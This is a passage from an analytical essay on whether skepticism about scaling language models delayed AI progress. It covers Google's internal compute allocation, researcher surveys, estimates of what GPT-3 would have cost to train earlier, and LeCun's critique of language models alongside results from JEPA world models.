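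- He gave 66% to a model before 2030 that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example one that beats a ten-year-old. For written questions this looks largely fulfilled, though people could argue for years about "few" and "embarrassing".
- The other three are about the first system that most people agree is AGI, so nobody can score them yet. He gave 90% to its descending from the deep learning behind GPT-3, 66% to its also doing without the symbolic methods Marcus favours, and 40% to its needing no further major change of approach.

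### Claims that no result could test

Marcus's deeper objection was that better answers would still not show "genuine comprehension". As Alexander understood him, even a model that solved every reasoning problem might only be using something like a giant lookup table. On that reading, no test score could count against Marcus's view.

Bender and Koller's central claim has the same difficulty. They defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to convey about something outside language. Under that definition, a system that learns only from the form of words cannot acquire meaning, however well it writes. The conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so a model's answers, whether impressive or foolish, can neither confirm nor refute it. Bisk and colleagues made a similar claim when they wrote that models search blindly for patterns "void of meaning". These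 may be sound positions in the philosophy of language, but they are not forecasts of what a machine will be able to do, although critics and their opponents have both often treated them that way.

### How many researchers doubted scale

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their peers would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

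Another answer is closer to Altman's complaint, since 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half by 2032.

So most of these researchers doubted that scale would be enough. But a person could reject the statement that 17% agreed with and still expect a great deal from larger models, because that statement covers every important problem and allows no new techniques. In the same survey, 57% called recent large-scale models a significant step toward AGI. Respondents split 51 to 49 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be over what the word means.

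The sample also included only 327 people, about 5% of those eligible. It overrepresented Americans and underrepresented Asian researchers, and 73% of respondents worked in academia, where few could afford to train a large model.

"Generation" also seems the wrong word for these doubters, because the respondents ranged from doctoral students to senior professors and no demographic group's membership correlated strongly with any answer. The percentages also don't measure the certainty that Altman objected to, because they count weak and outright agreement together. The typical doubter in 2022 believed that nearly half of the field disagreed, which suggests that doubt about scale was not a confident orthodoxy. But the survey came two years after GPT-3 and cannot show what researchers believed in 2018 or 2019, when such doubt would have been more likely to hold anyone back.

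## Did doubt delay the field, and by how much?

Most of the language specialists who answered the 2022 survey doubted that scale would be enough. Doubt like theirs could have held the field back, as Altman claims, only if the doubters controlled something a large training run needed, such as chips, money, jobs or a place to publish, and withheld it because of their doubts. Larger models must also have been feasible sooner than they came.

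After GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens and learned nothing from failed predictions. Even if that is right, researchers who forecast badly did not delay anyone else's work unless they also controlled funding.

### Who had the chips at Google

The best evidence for Altman's claim comes from Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on language models. In Latent Space's interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described an internal "Brain Credit Marketplace", in which researchers used credits to buy time on chips. To run a giant job, he said, you "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, already wanted a trillion-parameter model. Luan thinks Google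 would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its AI chips.

This fits Altman's recollection that researchers wanted the computing power divided up. It is less clear that doubt about scale was their reason. Under such a rule, a giant run can fail to get enough chips even if every researcher believes in scale, because each also has a paper to finish. If each of 19 colleagues were 90% likely to give up their chips, all 19 would agree only about one time in seven. Luan mostly blames the organization, which he says had no habit of moving resources toward the few ideas that were working. A senior manager convinced about scale could presumably have overruled the market, so doubt among senior managers may have played some part.

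Google did build large models, though. In January 2017 Shazeer, Geoffrey Hinton, Google's Jeff Dean and others described a network with up to 137 billion parameters, only a small fraction of which it used on any one token. In January 2020 the company presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and 341 gigabytes of training text, according to The Next Web's *Google claims its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* (2020). Google trained Meena for 30 days on 2,048 cores of its AI chips, according to its paper. If the chips ran at ordinary efficiency, that is roughly a third of the computation GPT-3 needed.

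So one team at Google could get chips for a run of nearly the right scale, but it used them to train a model about one sixty-seventh the size of GPT-3. That looks more like not knowing how to scale than refusing to. Luan woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was training GPT-3, because he expected Shazeer to get there first. He evidently did not think at the time that the rest of the field had dismissed scale.

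### Other laboratories, money and publication

DeepMind, which Google owned but ran separately, was also willing to do large training runs. In October 2017 it described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet. That is roughly half of what GPT-3's training later took. The same analysis found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

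These numbers suggest that the field did not distrust scale in general. Some of the largest training runs were for games rather than language. DeepMind may have been wrong to prefer Go, but no public record shows that it considered and rejected a giant language model in 2017. It trained Gopher at the end of 2020, about six months after GPT-3 appeared.

LeCun directed the AI laboratory at Meta, then called Facebook, until 2018, so the company is an obvious place to look for a delay caused by doubt. But in 2019, Facebook researchers improved BERT, a language model from Google, largely by training it longer on ten times as much text. Meta did not release a model of GPT-3's size until May 2022, two years after GPT-3, but no public evidence links that lag to LeCun's opinions.

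OpenAI's own history slightly complicates Altman's claim, because even the believers in scaling there divided their effort among different approaches for a while. Luan recalls Ilya Sutskever constantly telling colleagues that data centers would cover the world. But Luan also says that the direction became clear only once results came in, and a good deal of the company's early effort went into a program that played the video game Dota.

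Doubters did not keep money from OpenAI for long either. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, ten months before GPT-3. Luan had shown Microsoft's leaders a slightly enlarged GPT-2 at the last meeting before the investment.

Luan and Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, expected the field's senior figures to hate the paper and say it lacked novelty, because it described the model in about a paragraph. OpenAI released it anyway. In December 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award, which suggests that the field's gatekeepers were not determined to keep out work on scaling.

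Universities control degrees and academic jobs, so a student who spent three years enlarging a known model might well have struggled to find a post. Disdain for scale probably harmed individual careers most in universities. But universities had no large clusters of chips, so they could not have slowed scaling by withholding them.

### Google's chatbots and the fear of releasing them

Google had a strong chatbot years before ChatGPT and did not release it, but a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation gives reasons quite different from doubt about scaling. The public can read the investigation on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

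The engineer Daniel De Freitas started what became Meena as a side project around 2018. His team later asked to release it, if only in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because they thought it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. Some employees remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. Shazeer then joined the team, which renamed the system LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

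Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally asked the two men to stay, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character. Shazeer has since given much the same explanation, saying in Business Insider's *A former Google researcher behind a seminal AI paper* (2023) that Google was afraid of what would follow if its chatbot said something wrong.

Nobody involved withheld computing power because they thought a larger model would fail. Google's executives worried about the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue. They had some grounds for caution, since tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. OpenAI had also held back the full GPT-2 at first, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text.

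Caution about products may still have slowed research indirectly. ChatGPT set off a race among companies and a rush of investment, and an equally popular chatbot in early 2020 might have started both nearly three years sooner. That delay could be longer than any scaling skeptics caused. However, Meena might not have been good enough to set off such a race, and in any case Altman was complaining about people who were sure that scaling would not work.

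### Can eminent scientists block a field without trying?

Prominent skeptics might also slow a field without controlling any resources, if other people avoid challenging them. One strong quantitative study of this, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at what happened to small areas of biomedical research after a leading figure died.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The study used an algorithm that groups papers by content rather than by citations to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. It compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive. Publication trends were similar in both groups before the deaths, so a later divergence probably reflects the scientist's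 death.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the newcomers had not been active in the subfield before. Their work was unusually good as measured by citations, and the number of their papers that reached the top 1% rose by about 38%.

The stars had rarely had formal power to keep these people out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. They also found signs that a star's surviving collaborators could keep newcomers out by controlling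 grants, though those estimates are much less certain.

This supports the idea that disdain for scale could steer ambitious researchers elsewhere, even if no one refused them anything. Luan expected senior figures to sneer at the GPT-2 paper, which is a small example of that pressure, although he and Radford went ahead.

But the result applies only weakly to language models. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields with a different structure, especially "big science" that needs expensive, specialized equipment. Training a model like GPT-3 is closer to that than to running one of many small biology laboratories. AI's leading figures also disagreed openly with one another, and a newcomer backed by Microsoft didn't need a professor's approval. The study also measures papers and citations, and an 8.6% rise in papers can't be converted into months or years of lost progress.

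The study's review of earlier research gives Altman's claim less support. Whenever researchers had tested the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory, they had found little support for it. The deterrent effect in biology concerned ordinary work within an accepted framework. Whether scaling counts as a revolution or as ordinary work is debatable, but the earlier tests mostly failed to find a whole generation of older scientists resisting a new theory.

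### At most three years

Doubt about scaling could have delayed the path from the transformer to GPT-3 by at most about three years. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020.

Scaling probably would not have worked nearly as well earlier, with the networks that came before the transformer. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. LSTMs were harder to spread across many chips, and in Kaplan and colleagues' tests they stopped benefiting from additional context after about 100 tokens. Someone who believed in scaling in 2015 would therefore have spent more money on a worse model. If Altman meant doubt about neural networks of any kind, the delay could be decades long, but LeCun was one of the people harmed by that doubt.

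Could anyone have afforded to train GPT-3 in 2017? Nobody seems to have published a 2017 price, so the estimate here is original and rough. It starts from the 3.15 × 10²³ arithmetic operations used to train GPT-3. Lambda, which rents out AI chips, calculated in 2020 that this would take one Nvidia V100 chip about 355 years and cost about $4.6 million at the lowest rental prices.

Working backward to June 2017 requires the rate at which computation got cheaper. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years across all graphics chips and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Epoch AI later found faster growth, 49% a year, for the chips companies have bought since 2023. That rate comes from a later period, but it works as a pessimistic case.

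| Assumed improvement per dollar | Price in June 2017 relative to May 2020 | Estimated cost of GPT-3's final run in June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.46 years | 2.3 times | about $10 million |
| Doubles every 2.07 years | 2.7 times | about $12 million |
| Grows 49% a year | 3.2 times | about $15 million |

The true figure could be higher, because chips improve in jumps. The V100, which has circuits designed for neural networks, reached customers only in the second half of 2017, and a run on its predecessor might have cost $20 million or more. Failed runs, smaller trial models and salaries could also have multiplied the total cost several times.

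A handful of companies could have paid to develop GPT-3 sooner. DeepMind alone spent about $442 million in 2017, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon were far richer. OpenAI could not have comfortably afforded it, since it spent only about $7.9 million on cloud computing that year. Almost no university department could have come close to affording it. Only the managers of perhaps half a dozen companies could therefore have brought GPT-3 forward, so the headline's "whole generation" looks much too broad.

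In June 2017, the field lacked knowledge as well as money. Nobody had trained a transformer to predict text at scale, measured how its loss fell with size, or worked out how to split such a large model across hundreds of chips. Even researchers convinced that scaling would work had to learn these things. OpenAI published GPT-1 a year after the transformer, GPT-2 eight months after that, and the scaling laws another eleven months later. A richer laboratory with complete conviction might have taken these steps faster, but it would probably still have needed at least a year to 18 months. Somebody could therefore have saved perhaps 18 months to two years. Google's way of allocating chips and ignorance of what a larger model would do also contributed to that delay, so doubt seems more likely to account for less than a year of it than for all of it.

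Growth in computation also suggests that the delay was modest. Training GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as much computation as training the larger translation model in the original transformer paper. That means computation doubled roughly every two and a half months, faster than the 3.4 months OpenAI had measured for record-breaking runs. The comparison somewhat favors language models, because they started well below the largest runs of 2017 and had room to catch up.

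Saving a year in 2020 would not necessarily have put the field a year ahead in 2026. Later models needed chips that did not yet exist, and an early start doesn't help much while a laboratory waits for hardware. But an earlier GPT-3 might have persuaded companies to order more chips and data centers sooner. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger.

### The opposite charge

Some researchers think enthusiasm for language models has held AI back more than doubt did. François Chollet, who created a widely used neural-network library, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". His reasons were that OpenAI had caused leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research and that excitement over language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He regarded these models as an off-ramp on the road to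 AGI. He said AI progressed faster in 2015 or 2016, when a thousand times fewer people worked on it, because they explored more directions.

Chollet's charge should face the same test as Altman's. The evidence supports it on control of scarce resources, since companies that believe in language models hold most of the chips and much of the talent. They also withhold results. Mike Knoop, who was launching a research prize with Chollet, pointed out that the papers on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini left out the technical details. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a news report on the company's new publishing rules, describes repeated and intense reviews by senior staff before publication, and researchers who left as a result. But the companies' motive for secrecy was mainly commercial and had little to do with certainty about scaling.

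Chollet's claim that AGI would otherwise have arrived sooner is much weaker. He did not name a method that would have reached it faster with the same resources. Much of the money would not have gone to other AI research, because the success of language models was what attracted investors. The interview also took place only 19 months after ChatGPT's release. A diversion that recent could delay AGI by five to ten years only if people kept pursuing the wrong approach long afterward, so his estimate was largely a forecast.

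Results on Chollet's own test soon cast doubt on part of that forecast. He had designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, so that memorized answers would not help, and in June 2024 he argued that existing methods had reached a plateau on it. Knoop expected the test to take years to solve. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in its most expensive configuration. This was above the 85% target he and Chollet had set for their main prize, although o3 used far more computation than the contest allowed. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2024), Chollet called the jump "surprising and important" and wrote that all intuition about AI's abilities would need updating. In his defense, o3 was more than a larger text predictor. It spent a great deal of computation on each puzzle, and in June he had said that progress would need deeper search as well as memorized knowledge.

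Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made a milder complaint than Chollet's, though the two are easy to confuse. In January 2026 he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant laboratories could no longer share some research as openly, which he called "a shame" but understandable. Albergotti, not Hassabis, suggested that the commercial success of generative AI might delay whatever comes after it. Hassabis did not quantify the effect of secrecy. Other laboratory employees have told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because people change jobs so often that ideas spread anyway.

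Hassabis also said that companies must now divide their chips between training models and serving users. This leaves fewer chips for research, though the users help pay for them. DeepMind may be less constrained than its rivals. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) says Google's cash gives its scientists the freedom to pursue speculative research. When Axios asked Hassabis at Davos about pressure to make money from sources such as advertising, he said he felt none that would force "knee-jerk decisions".

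## LeCun's case that language models are a dead end

In June 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, LeCun published his alternative to language models in a position paper. He asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could plan over both short and long periods. In the abstract, which Benzon reproduced in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a machine that learns a predictive model of the world at several levels of detail. The paper described a design but no working system. "I can't give you the details of how we build rockets," LeCun said in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, "but here are the basic principles."

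Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a May 2025 interview in which LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would never produce AI at a human level. The phrase "dead end" comes from the headline of a New York Times interview listed in January by NYU (2026), where he is a professor.

LeCun's claim is narrower than the section title suggests. He calls language models useful and says they handle text well. He told James Manyika of Google that he had no doubt machines would someday match people in every domain, but that this would take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He directs much of his criticism at what he calls a "pure LLM", one that produces its answer token by token without searching among alternatives.

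Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called it "more or less consensus" that scaling language models would not lead to superintelligence, but argued that companies needed good language models anyway. That is one journalist's impression, and several heads of AI companies would dispute it. Still, it fits badly with Altman's account of a few stubborn people betting against the obvious.

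### Do errors pile up?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that long answers must therefore go wrong. Let e be the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability:

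P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this gives 37%, the same as for the earlier 100-step task. At 1,000 tokens, the probability is about one in 23,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent of each other, which LeCun himself called a very strong assumption when he made the argument to Lex Fridman in 2024. If a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong on average but makes all its mistakes in one answer out of ten, the other nine answers are perfect, even at 1,000 tokens. Real errors do cluster this way to some extent, because most tokens are easy (the end of a common phrase, for example) and a few involve a real decision.

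The formula also leaves no room for correction. Suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a chance r, at each later token, of noticing and getting back on track. The probability of being on track after n tokens is then:

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

If r is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. If e is still 0.01 and r is 0.1, the probability settles at about 0.91, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. This is only a toy model, but it shows that the probability of a correct answer depends heavily on whether mistakes are permanent. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, abandon an approach partway through and still finish with the right answer.

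Even if errors were independent and permanent, the argument would not show that scaling fails, because scaling can reduce e, the probability of an error at each token. At e = 0.00001, a 1,000-token answer stays correct 99% of the time. The formula sets no lower limit on e.

The argument applies best to irreversible mistakes. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it by acknowledging the error. The argument also applies when a model fails to notice its mistake and builds on it for hours. LeCun's own systems have the same problem, as the V-JEPA 2 paper acknowledges (see below).

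### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's second argument is that text contains too little information about the world. He compares the text used to train a language model with the data that reaches a young child's brain through the eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The rest of the calculation has changed over time:

| | His 2024 version | His 2025 version |
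|---|---|---|
| Data through the optic nerves | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million bytes a second |
| Child's total after four years | about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Model's training text | 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 9 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's total divided by the model's | about 58 | about 1.3 |

So the child's lead in data shrank from a factor of more than 50 to almost nothing. Larger training sets explain part of the change, but most of it came from a tenfold cut in LeCun's estimate of how much data the optic nerve carries. His point survives in a weaker form, since a child takes in as much data in four years as a model gets from text that would take a person many thousands of years to read. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still using the comparison in July 2026.

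One objection is that most of what a child sees is redundant. A wall looks the same from one second to the next, so counting bytes overstates how much a child learns from looking at it. LeCun answers that a system that learns by prediction needs redundancy, because it can predict one part of its input from another only if the two are related. This is fair, but it weakens the comparison. If the value of data depends on its structure, the number of bytes is a poor guide to which source teaches more. Text may be unusually valuable per byte, because people have already selected what they thought was worth recording.

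People who are blind from birth are harder for LeCun to explain, because they develop full human intelligence without any of the visual data in his calculation. Their two auditory nerves have about 30,000 fibers each. At one byte per fiber per second, the rate in the 2025 version of his calculation, those nerves would deliver about 3.5 × 10¹² bytes in four years, less than a twentieth of the model's text. Blind children also get data from touch, and they move around and handle things. Their development shows that human intelligence doesn't require a huge volume of visual data, but it leaves open whether physical experience is necessary.

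LeCun's own research suggests that the amount of data is not the main limit. V-JEPA 2, the video model he helped build at Meta, learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. The robot it controlled still dropped cups. He could reasonably say that this shows the need for better learning methods, but the byte count adds little to that argument.

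The argument also applies mainly to models trained only on text. Many language models now learn from images and video too, although LeCun thinks they do so in the wrong way.

### Predicting every pixel

He gives the reason in his third argument. When the next token is uncertain, a language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which is feasible because a vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 entries. A small color picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 color values, each with 256 possible levels. The number of possible pictures has more than 470,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for each.

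A model that gives a single best guess does badly too. If a ball could roll left or right, the guess with the smallest average error shows a blurred ball in both places. Much of the detail also can't be predicted from what came before. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field.

LeCun's solution is to predict a description that leaves such details out, as scientists do. He told Manyika that the ideal gas law predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature without requiring the position and speed of every molecule, which would be impossible to measure.

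The best reply is that a model can produce a plausible future without listing the probability of every possible one. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from a picture in small steps, so they can start from pure noise and produce one sharp picture out of the many that would fit. Video generators built this way have become very good. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the company's announcement of its own model, reports that the model generates up to a minute of video that stays consistent in three dimensions as the camera moves, and that it keeps improving with more training compute.

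Machines can predict video in detail, but LeCun has some evidence that detailed prediction is a poor basis for action. Assran and colleagues, who developed V-JEPA 2, adapted Nvidia's video generator Cosmos to plan a robot arm's movements. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, and the robot never managed to pick up an object and put it down in the right place. With V-JEPA 2, choosing an action took 16 seconds, and the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with a cup and 50% with a box. However, the team was testing its own model against a competing approach, made only ten attempts per task, and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. A faster generator might do much better.

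The argument doesn't apply to language models' work with text, as LeCun himself acknowledges. He says producing a probability distribution over words is "easy because there's a finite number of possible words".

### Knowing what an action will do

LeCun's fourth argument is that a system must be able to predict the effects of its actions to act reliably. A machine with a world model can simulate several plans and choose the best, even in situations it has never encountered. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions".

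Taken literally, that claim is false. A language model can predict what will happen if someone deletes a database table or heats a sealed can, and coding agents use such predictions all the time. LeCun's prediction about the pushed table failed for the same reason. A more careful and much more plausible version of the claim is that these predictions are unreliable when words describe the situation poorly, such as when a hand closes around a wet glass. Altman partly agreed with this version when he said that robotics will need world models.

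LeCun also objects that a pure language model produces an answer without searching for alternatives and comparing them. He accepts that some systems now generate many candidates and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls this "very primitive" and says such systems are no longer pure LLMs. He would rather have the machine search through abstract representations than strings of words.

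This makes LeCun's position harder to test. If a system stops being a language model once it searches, its success can't count as evidence against his position. Altman used the term "language model" more broadly, so the two may again be talking about different things.

LeCun usefully separates programs and mathematical proofs from other kinds of work. He told Manyika that a computer can run programs and check proofs, so a system can rate its own output. For other work, people must supply the ratings or the right answers. He argued that there will always be unusual questions they did not cover, and that on those the system suddenly "looks totally stupid". On this view, mathematics is one of the areas where language models should do best, which is a second reason why the geometry result is weak evidence against him.

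Acting may not require an explicit world model either. A robot can learn to choose actions directly from what it sees, without predicting their effects. Some of the robot results below favor that approach.

### How JEPA works

JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's attempt to build the kind of world model he describes. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper he co-wrote, describe an especially simple version with 15 million parameters. It works as follows:

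1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns a video frame into a list of numbers called a representation, written z.
2. A predictor, a second network, takes the representation and an action, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and predicts the representation of the next frame, written ẑ.
3. The encoder also processes the frame that actually came next. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations, ‖ẑ − z‖².
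4. Training adjusts both networks to make this loss smaller. The encoder therefore has a reason to keep what the predictor can predict and drop what it can't.

None of these steps compares pixels. The representation is abstract because of what it captures, and it can be larger than the frame it describes. V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers for each frame, which itself has roughly 197,000 color values.

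The design has a serious weakness called collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same representation. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing about the video. Researchers have several ways to prevent this. V-JEPA 2 produces the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. The loss cannot adjust this copy directly, so training can't simply push both encoders toward the same constant output. The method works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why.

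They prefer to add a second term to the loss:

Loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Z is a large batch of representations, and λ sets the weight of the second term. SIGReg measures how far the batch is from a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. It projects the points onto 1,024 random lines and checks whether they form a bell curve along each. Identical representations would form a spike, which SIGReg penalizes heavily.

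To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then generates many random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead, and measures how far each predicted result is from the goal. It keeps the best sequences, generates similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the beginning of the best plan, then the system observes again and makes a new plan.

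Looking again limits how much errors compound, because each new picture replaces a prediction with an observation. A language-model agent does something similar when it runs its code and reads the error message.

### V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. They first trained an encoder with a billion parameters to predict representations of hidden parts of videos. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, paired with a record of the arm's movements. This data had no labels for what the robot was trying to do or whether it had succeeded.

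They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot movements. The figures are averages over ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
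| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is a strong result for so little robot data, and it supports LeCun's idea that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching. The tasks were simple, though. For the last two, the team gave the system two pictures of intermediate steps, which may be why it did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

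The V-JEPA 2 paper lists among its limitations the problem LeCun sees in language models, that errors accumulate as its model predicts further ahead from its own predictions. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially the further ahead the model predicts. Predicting abstract representations does not remove either difficulty.

Scale helped too. More video, a larger encoder, longer training and sharper, longer clips together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. The team also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size. This suggests JEPA could become part of language models rather than replace them.

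### The results of 2026

LeCun's 2022 paper called for planning at several levels of detail, and four years later his group made this work in simulation. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a rough plan, and its predictions become goals for the next level down. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, its success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, and planning took less computation. The higher levels retained information about the robot's position but lost information about its legs, much as LeCun had said they should.

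A fourth level lowered success to 63%. Three levels also failed on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. On video of real robots, Zhang and colleagues tested only how well the plans matched recorded movements, without running a robot.

Meta continued the research after LeCun left. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters, the largest so far for a JEPA, on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found a scaling law for the error L in the model's imagined futures, where C is training compute and E is the error that remains however large C becomes:

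L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

A, α and γ are fitted constants. Unlike in an ordinary power law, the exponent changes with compute. The team fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

LeCun's design improves predictably with scale, as language models do. Some abilities appeared only in the larger runs. In simulation, for example, no model could push an object toward a target until training compute reached about 10²² operations. That fits Altman's complaint about dividing up computing power.

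But scale alone wasn't enough. On a task that required reaching around an obstacle, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Performance rose steadily with compute only after the team trained the models on longer chains of their own predictions, which taught them to handle their own errors. This training also lowered E, the part of the error that more compute could not remove.

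Zholus and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm, giving it a single picture of the final result. They also tested π₀.₅ and π₀-FAST, two models that take written instructions and choose movements directly. Both build on models trained on images and language.

| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
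| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the comparison is loose, because the models were trained differently and received their goals in different forms. They suspect that the language-based models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in their training data. If so, that is an example of the brittleness LeCun complains about. On the hardest task, though, the best language-based model succeeded about twice as often as RoboJEPA, although neither approach was close to reliable. By late 2026, general-purpose language models were controlling simulated robots too.

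Late in May 2026, within days of Altman's talk, researchers close to LeCun posted a proof about JEPA. According to *GURU* (2026), it shows that a model trained with the bell-curve method recovers the variables that govern a system if the system's rules stay constant and random disturbances are simply added on. Much of the real world does not meet those conditions. Tech Times reported that a second paper from the same circle, posted the same week, found current world models brittle.

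JEPA has received far less money and computation than language models. The largest RoboJEPA run used about 30% of the computation that trained GPT-3 in 2020. JEPA's modest results therefore don't show that the approach will fail, though they also don't yet show that it can do what LeCun says language models can't.

### AMI Labs

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. The parting was not entirely friendly, and in January he publicly called Alexandr Wang, who led Meta's new superintelligence team, "inexperienced". His new company is Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a name he had already used for his research program at Meta. Wikipedia's *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* dates the company's founding in Paris to 15 December 2025.

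In March 2026 AMI announced $1.03 billion in seed funding. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta's ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on the wrong technology*, called it Europe's largest seed round. The investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before adding their money, although it had only about a dozen employees. They included Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Singapore's Temasek and Nvidia, which makes most of its money from the chips that train and run language models and so profits whether or not LeCun is right. Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran the health company Nabla, is chief executive, and LeCun is executive chairman.

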